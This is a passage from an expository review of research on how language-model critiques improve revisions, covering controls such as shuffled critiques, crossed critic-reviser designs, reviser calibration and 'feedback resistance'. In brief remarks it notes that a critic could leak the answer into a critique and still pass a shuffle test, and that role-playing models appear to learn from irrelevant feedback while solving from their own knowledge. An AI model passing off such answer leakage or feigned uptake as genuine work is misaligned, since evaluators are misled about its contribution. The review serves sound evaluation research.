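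The success of repeated guessing also depends heavily on the checker. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead of using the checker, GPT-4 did about as well as it had with one attempt. When GPT-4 checked and criticised its own answers, it did worse than with one attempt on three of the four tasks, and its success rate on graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The exception was again Blocksworld, where self-criticism raised the success rate from 40% to 55%, still well below the rate with the reliable checker.

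Resampling is a hard control for a critic to beat on programs or puzzles, where answers can be checked easily and reliably. For an essay, the alternative to a critique is usually a single direct revision, or several revisions with a fallible judge choosing among them.

### Giving the reviser someone else's critique

Kim and colleagues ran the fullest set of controls on writing of this kind. The drafts were responses by Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of varied writing tasks. Kim and colleagues had the same model revise them, with the same instructions, settings and scoring throughout, so that only the feedback differed:

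- With no critique, the reviser had to improve the draft unaided.
- The generic critique was a fixed text asking for better correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality.
- The shuffled critiques came from a critic that Kim and colleagues had trained for this reviser, but each was about a different draft.
- The matched critiques came from the same critic and were about the right draft.

They also tested matched critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that had no special training as a critic. The drafts scored 72.33 on average. The last column below subtracts the gain from direct revision:

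| Feedback | Score of revision | Revision gain | Attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 73.30 | +0.97 | – |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 | +0.04 |
| Shuffled critique, trained critic | 72.88 | +0.55 | −0.42 |
| Matched critique, trained critic | 75.11 | +2.78 | +1.81 |
| Matched critique, untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.82 | +1.49 | +0.52 |

Revising without a critique raised the score by about one point, and generic advice added almost nothing to that. The shuffled critiques had the trained critic's usual style and subject matter, yet they led to lower scores than direct revision. So the success of the matched critiques depended on their comments about the particular draft. Subtracting the gain from direct revision leaves 1.81 of their 2.78 points, about two thirds, as the effect of the critiques. Subtracting the gain from shuffled critiques instead would give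 2.23 points, which overstates the effect because it includes the harm that irrelevant advice seems to have done.

The untrained critic looks much weaker after subtracting the 0.97 that the reviser could have gained alone. Its revision gain of 1.49 is more than half of the trained critic's 2.78, but the remaining 0.52 is less than a third of the trained critic's 1.81. The revision gains rank the two critics correctly but greatly understate the relative difference between them.

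Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. In their main experiment, repeated runs on WritingBench typically varied by about 0.1 points, so the 0.52 is probably more than noise, unlike the 0.04 for generic advice. But they did not shuffle the larger model's critiques, so it is unclear how much of the 0.52 depended on remarks about the particular draft.

Shuffling also does not detect answer leakage. If a critic wrote the missing paragraph itself and put it in the critique, the critique would help with the draft it was written for and be useless for any other, so the critic would easily pass this test.

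Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, found the same order when they used critiques as training material. They trained a model to correct a flawed answer using a critique, then tested it on new mathematics problems without critiques. Only the critiques differed between versions of the training data. The model solved 31.7% of the problems from a 2023 American school competition after training on relevant critiques, 26.7% after training with a fixed generic text in their place, and 18.3% after training on critiques of unrelated problems.

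The order was the same on two other sets of problems, but the differences were smaller. On the harder set, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the gap between relevant and irrelevant critiques was less than two problems on average, so it is weak evidence by itself. The experiment measured what a model learns from critiques during training, not how well it revises a particular draft, but it supports the idea that irrelevant criticism can be worse than an empty remark.

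### Revisers that can already solve the problem

Irrelevant feedback does much less harm when the reviser knows the answer. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play the part of a student who has got a mathematics question wrong because of some misconception. Another model played the teacher. Its feedback addressed either the student's actual misconception or a different one from the same area of mathematics, or it just said that the answer was wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers after feedback for three of the models, on a set of problems called Malrule:

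| Model | Actual misconception | Different misconception | "Wrong" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 68 | 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 | 89 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 94 | 93 |

The other four models, three from the Qwen3 family and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, behaved like GPT-OSS-120B. They corrected the answer more than 90% of the time, regardless of the feedback they received. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning made little difference.

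Do and colleagues regard this as a failure to simulate students faithfully. A real student with a misconception would tend to keep it until somebody addressed it, whereas the models stop playing the student and solve the problem from their own knowledge. In one case, a model received feedback about the wrong misconception but still corrected its answer by reasoning that absolute values cannot be negative, a fact mentioned only in the other version of the feedback.

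The task was too easy for the reviser to be a good test of a critic. All the drafts were wrong, so these percentages are recovery rates. A critic that said only "wrong" could have achieved 93%, so a recovery rate of 96%, which would normally suggest an excellent critic, is weak evidence of one here. Reading the revisions would not have revealed this, because the models usually discussed the feedback in their explanations, even when it was irrelevant, and so looked as though they had learned from it.

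The results for Llama-3.3-70B also show why a generic control may be too weak. Feedback on the actual misconception beat a bare "wrong" by 18 points, but it beat feedback on a different misconception by only 2. A tester with only the generic control would have credited all 18 points to a correct diagnosis. Most of the benefit seems to have come from getting any detailed feedback on the topic. (Since the other misconception came from the same area of mathematics, some of that feedback may have been useful by accident.)

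### Controls that leave the question open

A large attributable gain is convincing only if the control is sound. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, on tasks including shopping on a simulated website and doing experiments in a simulated laboratory. After a first attempt, the agent made eight more, either with critiques or without. They compared the average score of the new attempts with the first attempt's score, and repeated this early, midway and late in the agent's training.

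The critiques seemed to make a large difference. In the shop, the new attempts scored 5.4 to 7.5 points higher than the first when the agent had critiques, and 0.2 to 0.8 points higher when it had none. In the laboratory, the gains were 2.8 to 3.8 points with critiques and 0.3 to 0.4 without. Extra attempts cannot explain the difference, since there were eight in both conditions. Writing the critiques also added little time. In each round of training in the shop, it took about 10 seconds, while the new attempts took 272.

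But the control had almost no chance of showing a gain, because Li and colleagues averaged the eight attempts instead of taking the best, and fresh attempts by the same agent should on average score the same as its first. The comparison therefore rules out little besides luck. The critic also saw the official score and the scoring rules, so it may have helped partly by passing on information that the unaided agent lacked.

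Shuffled critiques would have been especially useful here because the instructions limited the critic to one or two high-level suggestions and forbade it to mention details of the attempt. Such general advice might help with many shopping tasks, whichever attempt prompted it.

The same question arises when people write the critiques. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked finance professionals to compare AI-written briefs about companies, vote for the best of three, and explain what they liked and would change. A language model then produced two revisions of the winning brief. For one, it used a digest of the written comments. For the other, it had only the vote result and the competing briefs, and had to infer what made the winner better and what was still missing.

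A hundred other professionals rated the original briefs and both of the model's revisions without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the originals averaged 6.87, the revisions based on comments 7.33, and the revisions based on votes 7.29. Both kinds of revision scored significantly higher than the originals. Writing the comments took the experts most of the effort, but the revisions based on them scored only 0.04 points higher than those based on votes, which was not a significant difference.

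The ratings behind that average varied by question. The revision based on comments had the highest rating on 22 of the 50 questions, the one based on votes on 10, and the original on 18. The model seemed better at cutting irrelevant material when it had only the votes, and in one case it shortened a rambling brief from 1,643 words to 478. With the comments, it was better at adding detail that suited the field.

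In the revision based on votes, the model also knew which brief the experts had preferred and could borrow from the others, so it wasn't a direct revision. Ling and colleagues did not include a plain request to improve the brief, so the votes may have contributed nothing either. Without that control, another of their results is also hard to interpret. The weakest briefs improved by up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 got worse by an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues attribute the decline to unnecessary restructuring and may be right, but each brief had only about ten ratings, so regression to the mean would produce some of the same pattern. A brief that got low ratings by chance tends to look worse than its revisions, and one that got unusually generous ratings tends to look better. Direct revisions of the same briefs would have shown how much of the pattern was due to the critiques.

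## Telling the critic's contribution from the reviser's skill

A tester who subtracts the direct revision's score learns how much a critique helped one reviser. Another reviser might have gained more from the same critique, or nothing. To separate the critic's contribution from the reviser's skill, a tester can use a crossed design, in which several critics review the same drafts and several revisers each revise every draft once with each critique of it.

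### Every critic with every reviser

In this invented example, critic A asks for small local repairs, while critic B asks the reviser to reorganise the whole piece. The figures are average revision gains.

| Feedback | Weak reviser | Strong reviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Critic A | +4 | +5 | +4.5 |
| Critic B | +1 | +8 | +4.5 |

A tester who had only the weak reviser would conclude that B's critiques are worthless, since they lead to the same gain as no critique. With the strong reviser, B beats A by 3 points. The choice of critic therefore matters a good deal and depends on the reviser, but a developer couldn't tell this from the averages, which are tied. The tie also depends on which revisers the tester included. With two strong revisers and one weak one, B's average would be a point higher than A's.

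Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. Here it is B's lead over A with the strong reviser, minus B's lead over A with the weak one:

interaction = (8 − 5) − (1 − 4) = 6

If the interaction were zero, B's lead would be the same with both revisers, and one reviser would be enough to compare the critics.

Starting from one critic-reviser pair and changing one role at a time takes fewer runs than testing every pair, but it can miss an interaction between critic and reviser. Critic A with the weak reviser produces a gain of 4 points. Switching to critic B lowers the gain by 3 points, while switching instead to the strong reviser raises it by 1. Adding up those changes predicts a gain of 2 for critic B with the strong reviser, but the actual gain is 8.

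The ranking of real critics does not always depend on the reviser. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* pairs versions of its critic from different points in training with different versions of the generator that builds the web pages. Later critics led to better pages with every generator, and later generators produced better pages with every critic. The score rose from 38.4 for an early pair to 41.5 for the latest pair. But these scores are for the finished pages, so some of the later generators' advantage may come from better drafts rather than better revising.

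### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues changed one role at a time on 1,000 WritingBench tasks, using models with no special training as critics or revisers. In five comparisons they replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, and in four they did the same with the reviser. AI judges rated critique quality and uptake separately, and WritingBench's evaluator measured the gain. The table gives the larger model's result minus the smaller model's, on a 10-point scale. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

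| Role enlarged | Held fixed | Critique quality | Uptake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-4B as reviser | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B as reviser | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-32B as reviser | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B as reviser | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B as reviser | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
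| Reviser, 4B to 32B | Qwen3-4B drafts, 32B critiques | – | +1.296 | +0.375 |
| Reviser, 8B to 32B | Qwen3-8B drafts, 32B critiques | – | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Reviser, 3B to 70B | Llama-3.2-3B drafts, 70B critiques | – | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Reviser, 8B to 70B | Llama-3.1-8B drafts, 70B critiques | – | +1.094 | +0.322 |

A larger reviser raised the gain by 0.39 on average, compared with 0.09 for a larger critic. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser, and that a larger critic does not reliably give more useful feedback.

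The second part of that seems slightly too pessimistic, because all five larger critics did raise the gain, if only a little. For Qwen3-8B, the larger critic added 0.094 on this scale, or 0.94 on the 100-point scale, which is about as much as the same reviser gained by revising with no critique (0.97).

The two halves of the table also measure slightly different things. When only the critic changes, the draft and the reviser stay the same, so the direct revision would also be the same and cancels out, which makes the extra 0.094 a difference in attributable gain. When the reviser changes, the direct revision may change too, so it doesn't cancel out. Qwen3-32B might have improved the drafts more than Qwen3-8B did even without the critiques, so some of the extra 0.314 may be ordinary writing skill. The rise in uptake suggests that some of it came from following the critiques better.

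The design also omits one pairing for Qwen3-8B's drafts, the small critic with the large reviser. There are results for the other three pairings of critic and reviser, but without this one we cannot tell whether the larger critic would have mattered more or less to a reviser better able to follow it.

### A better critique that asks for too much

The 32B critic lowered Qwen3-8B's uptake but raised its gain, and one of Kim and colleagues' examples helps to explain why. The task was a martial-arts story in which calligraphy had to shape the characters, the conflict and the themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival or confidant, linking calligraphy to freedom, and having the ending show the journey's effect on society. Qwen3-8B added the rival, expanded the mentor's role, and had villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace.

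The 32B critic recommended making the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue work together. The same reviser added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but it never connected the rival to the climax, and the dialogue stayed preachy. The judge of critiques scored the 32B critique higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but its uptake was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the simpler critique.

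Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap. They chose this example and three others because all four showed the pattern, and they warn against concluding that small critics are generally better. Uptake is also measured against what the critic asked for, so a reviser can more easily fall short of an ambitious critique. A reviser that carries out half of a large request may improve the story more than one that carries out all of a small request, which would explain how uptake could fall on average while the gain rose.

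If critiques can ask too much of a reviser, it might help to train a critic for the reviser it will serve. Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same starting model, each to help a different reviser: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. They then used each critic to produce revisions of Qwen3-8B's work, and trained Qwen3-8B on the revisions that a judge preferred to the drafts. Its WritingBench score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself, 2.75 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. (So critics trained for other revisers still helped.)

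These scores are for the answers Qwen3-8B wrote after training, so they are only indirect evidence about revisions. The matched critic had also practised with the largest of the three revisers, and working with a more capable reviser might produce a better critic regardless of matching. Kim and colleagues tried the critics on only one target. If they had also tried all three on Llama-3.2-3B, the critic trained for Llama should have won if matching matters, and the one trained for Qwen3-8B should have won if the reviser's capability explains the result.

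### When the critic seems not to matter

Changing the model in one role at a time can make critics look unimportant if strong models fill the other roles. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used models from two families on five tasks, including planning, logic puzzles and making programs faster. Their main experiment varied the size of the critic, the reviser or the draft's writer from 0.6B to 32B parameters, while a 32B model filled the other two roles.

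On meeting planning, the share of workable plans varied by 9 points across critics and by 32 points across revisers. On speeding up programs, the ranges were 4 and 50 points. The critic mattered least on all five tasks, in both families. However, having some critique did matter. Adding even the 0.6B critic raised the share of workable plans by about 10 points over direct revision. (Yang and colleagues did not test shuffled critiques.)

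To see why size made so little difference, Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques by hand. On logic puzzles, 70% of the 32B critic's critiques and 64% of the 0.6B critic's contained no misleading advice. The larger critic's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one plan, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy began before she was available. The small critic found only the error in Ronald's meeting, while the large one found both.

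A plan with either error scores zero, but a critique that misses Nancy's may not lower the score. A strong reviser that has to move Ronald's meeting may well check the rest of the timetable and find the second error itself. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller models in the fixed roles, but when they compared critics, the reviser always had at least 8B parameters. Their finding that critic size matters little may not hold for a reviser that needs every error pointed out.

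The reviser could also make the work worse. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revisions scored lower than the 32B model's drafts, even though a 32B critic had written the critiques. A tester who judged the critic by those revisions would have blamed it for the reviser's failures.

### GPT-4 and human programmers

An older experiment held the reviser fixed and found that the critic mattered a great deal. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, took 40 failed programs by GPT-4 and collected two critiques of each from a group of 16 human participants. They also took two critiques of each program from GPT-4. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs with each critique, and a repair counted only if the program passed every test. These are the percentages of successful repairs:

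| Source of critique | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.64 | 19.33 | 3.67 | 33.30 |
| Human programmers | 62.21 | 45.67 | 14.67 | 52.60 |

Overall, the human critiques led to 1.58 times as many successful repairs. The ratio was about 1.5 for introductory problems and about 4 for competition problems, but the second figure is rough because it comes from few programs and a very low starting rate. The drafts and the reviser were the same, so the difference must have come from the critiques.

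Accuracy is a better explanation than copying, which seems unlikely because only 2 of the 80 human critiques contained pseudocode or more than a single line of Python. Olausson and colleagues found obvious mistakes in 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques and in 7 of the human ones. The programmers were also somewhat more likely to suggest large changes, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

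This may also explain why Yang and colleagues got such a different result. Their largest and smallest critics differed by only six percentage points in how often they avoided misleading advice on logic puzzles, whereas the programmers were far more accurate than GPT-4. A larger model is not necessarily a much better critic, so comparing model sizes may be weak evidence of what a much better critic could achieve. Olausson and colleagues also gave weaker models critiques from stronger ones, for example giving GPT-3.5 critiques from GPT-4. In each case the weaker model solved more problems than it did with its own critiques, or when it wrote the same number of programs from scratch.

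GPT-4 is now a very old model, so its 33% is weak evidence about current models. The design is still a good way to isolate the critic's contribution.

### Do weaker revisers benefit more?

Kim and colleagues found that larger revisers gained more from the same critiques. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, published a month later, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They took answers to 500 hard questions and had a model insert one fault at a time, making 2,000 faulty drafts. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. For each fault, the same model wrote a short, casual complaint, as a user might, and included how to fix it.

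A large reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revised the drafts both with and without the complaint. A stronger model judged whether each fault was gone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also ran a smaller trial with a third reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, on about 400 drafts. The figures are percentages of faults fixed:

| Reviser | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference | Share of remaining faults fixed |
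|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 | +9.3 | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 80.8 | +31.6 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.5 | 54.7 | +6.2 | 12% |

(The paper also gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B, which would not change the argument.)

Which reviser scores higher depends on the measure. All the drafts began with the fault, so the raw gain is the percentage fixed with feedback, and Gemini leads Qwen by 95.6 to 80.8. In attributable gain, Qwen leads by 31.6 to 9.3. But Gemini could have gained at most 13.7 points, because it had already fixed the other drafts. The last column divides the attributable gain by the room left for improvement, and on this measure the two are roughly equal.

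So the two studies may not conflict. Kim and colleagues compared raw gains, and they measured direct revision only for Qwen3-8B, which improved the drafts by 0.97 points out of 100 without a critique. Qwen3-32B's lead over Qwen3-8B in attributable gain would disappear if Qwen3-32B improved the same drafts by about 4.1 points without a critique. That is possible, since it would be rewriting a weaker model's work, but nobody has measured it.

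But the baseline cannot be the whole explanation. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, models revised their own answers either unaided or with a list of the criteria they had failed. After one revision, Llama-3.1-8B met every criterion on 15.9% of problems with the list and 1.0% without it. The 70B model reached 43.2% and 4.8%, and the 405B model 45.0% and 5.5%. Even after subtracting the unaided result, the larger models gained more, about 38 points for the 70B and 40 for the 405B, compared with 15 for the 8B.

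Whether a stronger reviser gains more from feedback probably depends on whether it can find the faults by itself. Gemini found most of the inserted faults unaided, so feedback could add little. The Llama models' unaided revisions hardly ever met all the criteria, so the larger models could benefit from being better at carrying out instructions. The GPT-OSS-20B results are another reason to doubt a simple rule about size. It fixed about as many faults alone as Qwen3-8B did, but feedback helped it much less.

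Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried 1,000 pieces of real feedback from users' conversations with chatbots. The large reviser went from 70% to 89% and the small one from 26% to 53%. The small reviser again gained more, but it closed only about a third of its gap to 100%, compared with almost two thirds for the large one. These figures are less reliable because the judge's agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.24 for the real feedback, compared with 0.81 for the inserted faults.

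The result can reverse with a different score. When a judge chose the better of two revisions of the drafts with inserted faults, it preferred Gemini's revisions without feedback, by 37.8% to 27.2%, with the rest tied. For Qwen3-8B, it preferred the revisions with feedback, by 51.2% to 34.3%. Some of the preference for Gemini's unaided revisions may be justified, because both versions often fixed the fault and the unaided one may have been better written. But in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time.

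The judge did better on the corresponding cases for Qwen3-8B, choosing correctly in 80.8% of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that faults a strong reviser cannot find unaided are also hard for a similarly strong judge to notice. If they are right, an overall preference score will tend to undervalue critiques in the cases where a strong reviser needed them.

### Calibrating a reviser

A tester can check how well a reviser acts on critiques known to be accurate before using it to compare critics. The tester collects drafts with known faults, writes an accurate critique of each, and measures how often the reviser fixes the fault with and without the critique. If the reviser often fails even with an accurate critique, its failures with an untested critic are weak evidence against that critic.

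Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, ran an early check of this kind. They asked models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with about 350 million parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 1.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for one with about 6.7 billion and 38.5% for the largest, with 175 billion. The scoring was strict, since any other change to the sentence counted as a failure. But the instructions were very clear, so someone testing a critic with one of the smaller models as the reviser would have learned almost nothing about the critic. Scheurer and colleagues used only the largest models for the rest of their work.

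They then checked how often revised summaries took up points from feedback written by people. The revisions did so in 72% of cases, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had picked, from 20 revisions, the one most similar to the feedback. When the model had not seen the feedback, its revisions still matched points from it in 15% of cases, so a reviser can appear to follow a critique by coincidence.

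A year later, Jin, Mehri and colleagues tested critics and revisers separately on 551 answers with known faults (*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, 2023). On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' critiques scored between 3.0 and 3.7 for covering the known fault. When the same models received an accurate, detailed critique, their revisions scored between 4.86 and 4.99 for following it. The researchers concluded that future work should focus on improving the critiques.

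That may have been right, but the test of revisers was probably too easy. When the models were given only a vague version of the critique, their revisions still scored between 4.77 and 4.94 for following the detailed version. The models may have been able to find the faults with hardly any help, or ChatGPT, the judge, may have scored too generously. A direct revision would have helped settle this.

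Lee and colleagues' benchmark is a harder test of the reviser because a revision has to meet every criterion. After one revision with the full list of failures, Claude Opus 4.1 passed on 81.7% of problems, GPT-5 on 64.8% and Llama-3.1-8B on 15.9%. In another version of the test, the researchers gave feedback on only half of the criteria. The models mostly addressed the points they received and did poorly on the rest. The criteria without feedback are a good control because they show what the same reviser does unaided in the same revision.

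Perfect calibration scores are not to be expected. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found that revisers levelled off below the accuracy they should have reached, even with feedback from a model that had the correct answers. A tester can allow for such limits by comparing a critic's attributable gain with the gain from an accurate critique:

share of possible benefit = (S(revision with the critique) − S(direct revision)) ÷ (S(revision with an accurate critique) − S(direct revision))

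In the user-feedback study, the accurate critique added 31.6 points to Qwen3-8B's score. Identifying the problem without giving the fix added 16.7 points, or 53% of that gain, and saying only that there was a problem added 10.3, or 33%. The accurate critique included the fix, so a critic that never supplies answers could not be expected to reach 100%.

The calibration also shows which revisers are suitable for comparing critics. With Qwen3-8B, the gap between revising with no critique and revising with an accurate one is 31.6 points, which is wide enough to clearly separate good critics from bad ones. The gap is only 9.3 points with Gemini 3 Flash, because it fixes most of the faults unaided, and only 6.2 with GPT-OSS-20B, because it often fails to fix a fault even when told how. Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three, is therefore the best for testing critics on these drafts, even though Gemini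 produces the best revisions.

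## Why correct criticism can produce no improvement

A reviser may leave a fault in place even when the critique describes it accurately and explains how to fix it. In the trials by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did this with about a fifth of the inserted faults. An accurate critique can also produce no gain because the draft was already right or because the score doesn't reflect the repair. Most of these causes give little reason to fault the critic for a revision gain of zero.

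### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What the tester would find | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to fix | The draft already had the top score, or nearly | Repeat the trial with drafts known to be faulty |
| A true but trivial point | The reviser made the change, but nobody prefers the result | Have readers compare the two versions without knowing which is which |
| Ignored advice | The criticised part is the same as before | Compare the two versions at the place the critic named |
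| A failed attempt | The criticised part is different, but the fault is still there | Test for that one fault |
| A score that misses the repair | The fault is gone and readers prefer the revision, but the score is the same | Add a test that the original fault would fail |

The function that opens files in /safedir illustrates most of these. If the critic makes the true but trivial point that "full" is a vague name for a variable, the reviser can rename it, and the program will work exactly as before. If the critic warns about symlinks and the reviser returns the same code, it has ignored the advice. If it switches to os.path.commonpath and symlinks still get through, it has tried and failed. And if it blocks symlinks properly but the tester never wrote a symlink test, the repair won't raise the score.

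Scores that require everything to be right miss many repairs. For example, a program with two bugs still fails after the reviser fixes one of them.

If a fault disappears, that doesn't prove the reviser took the advice, because a strong reviser may fix it without help. To find out whether a reviser uses advice, a tester has to look at faults that the reviser leaves in place when it revises without a critique.

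### Correct feedback on drawings

Several of these causes appeared together in an experiment that Reux, Acher and colleagues describe in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026). They gave two models 100 requests to change drawings made with TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. A request might be, for example, to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark. A critic gave feedback on each attempt, the model revised its code in up to five steps, and people rated the resulting pictures.

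Gemini 3 Flash carried out about 75 of the 100 requests perfectly on its first attempt, so it had little left to fix, and critiques from language models raised that total by only a few. It did best, reaching 85, with a checker that gave no advice and only scored each picture by its similarity to versions that people had rated perfect. The checker helped mainly by stopping the process before Gemini could spoil a good drawing.

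Qwen3-VL-30B started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings, so it had far more room to improve. It reached 33 to 36 with critiques from Gemini, but it also reached about 28 to 30 with a generic critique, a fixed sentence saying that the change had not been made.

Reux and colleagues then read 138 revision steps. Some correct feedback was too vague to act on, named a fault without suggesting a fix, or covered only some of the faults. Some commented on flaws in the diagram that were unrelated to the request. Even when the feedback was good, the reviser sometimes left the code alone or made only part of the change. It also made changes that weren't visible in the picture, such as reformatting the code, adding comments, or shifting the whole drawing. Most revisions were no better than the drafts, mainly because the reviser did nothing or made these invisible changes. This happened mostly when Qwen was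 the reviser.

Comparing texts can be a misleading way to measure uptake. The invisible changes altered the code, so a simple comparison would have counted them as attempted repairs. It is also hard to tell why a reviser did nothing. Reux and colleagues note that it may have been unable to turn the advice into code, or too confident in the drawing it already had.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

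In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out bad feedback as the explanation. A model called the solver answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. To do this, it was given the correct answer, the solver's earlier attempts, and a full worked solution where one existed. The solver then tried again with the feedback and all its earlier attempts in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

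The critic was instructed not to reveal the answer, and a program replaced the answer with "[masked]" if it appeared anyway. For multiple-choice questions, the program hid the letter of the correct option.

The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models. There were nine tasks:

- competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500);
- factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA);
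- multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro) and on very hard science (GPQA);
- multiplication of five-digit numbers, in ordinary arithmetic and in base 16, which has sixteen digits instead of ten.

With this feedback, Llama-4-Maverick reached a final accuracy of 73.3% on AIME, compared with 46.6% when told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and accuracy then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy. On AIME, even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below it.

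The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that acted on all the feedback it received. Jiang and colleagues define it in words and give no formula, but they say that bad feedback lowers it, and they refer to their classification of unsolved problems for the details. So the calculation is presumably something like this:

target accuracy = final accuracy + share of all problems left unsolved despite good feedback

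If a solver ends at 80% and bad feedback explains a quarter of its remaining failures, the target is 95%. On this reading, a solver falls short of the target if it fails even one problem despite good feedback. The shortfall therefore restates the classification and provides no separate evidence for it.

To make the classification, another model, o4-mini, read the attempts and feedback for problems that the two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. These are the percentages it put down to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver had clear and accurate feedback and did not incorporate it:

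| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Most of the other failures came from poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini in 96% of the cases they checked. Some of the percentages are probably based on very few problems, though. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and 85.7% could be six out of seven.

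### Explanations that did not fit

Jiang and colleagues tested several possible causes of resistance:

- **Familiar subjects.** A solver might cling to beliefs about things it met often in training. But accuracy on PopQA showed no consistent relation to how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people and things in the question.
- **Longer reasoning.** Llama-4-Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the six-digit problems take more steps.
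- **Questions that defeat every model.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them never solved, only two defeated all three. The overlap was larger on AIME, at 5 out of 14.
- **Too little variety.** Making the solver's choices more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still stayed below the target.

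In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also ruled out overconfidence. They measured confidence by the average probability the model assigned to each word of its first answer, and found no relation to later improvement. They reversed this conclusion in the published version, where they used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. By this measure, confident answers were harder to correct. The two measures can easily disagree, because a model may give the same answer each time but word it differently.

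### Resistance or inability?

A student who cannot do long division will keep getting the answer wrong however good the teacher's comments are, and it would be odd to call that resistance. The instructions to o4-mini listed "too complicated" and "impossible to solve" as separate labels from "not following the feedback". But Jiang and colleagues report only three categories and do not explain where the "too complicated" cases went. On AIME, they count every failure as resistance. So either o4-mini judged that none of the unsolved problems was too hard for Claude 3.7, or the resistance figure includes problems that were too hard.

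The multiple-choice tasks are the best evidence that something other than inability was involved. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it understood nothing. When the feedback said only "wrong", Llama-4-Maverick still ended at 85.9% after up to ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues noticed that solvers often stayed with the same one or two options throughout. These solvers were failing to use even the simplest part of the feedback. (By the same reasoning, a high score on these questions after ten rounds would not show that a solver had understood its critic.)

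The results on base-16 multiplication suggest the opposite. No solver got above 20%, although the masking hid only the final summation and left the intermediate products visible. In one example, the worked solution ends by adding 30B86DD63 to 698370000. A solver that fails at that stage has probably accepted the critique and then got the addition wrong. Some of the feedback on this task was also faulty, because the critic wasn't very good at base 16 either.

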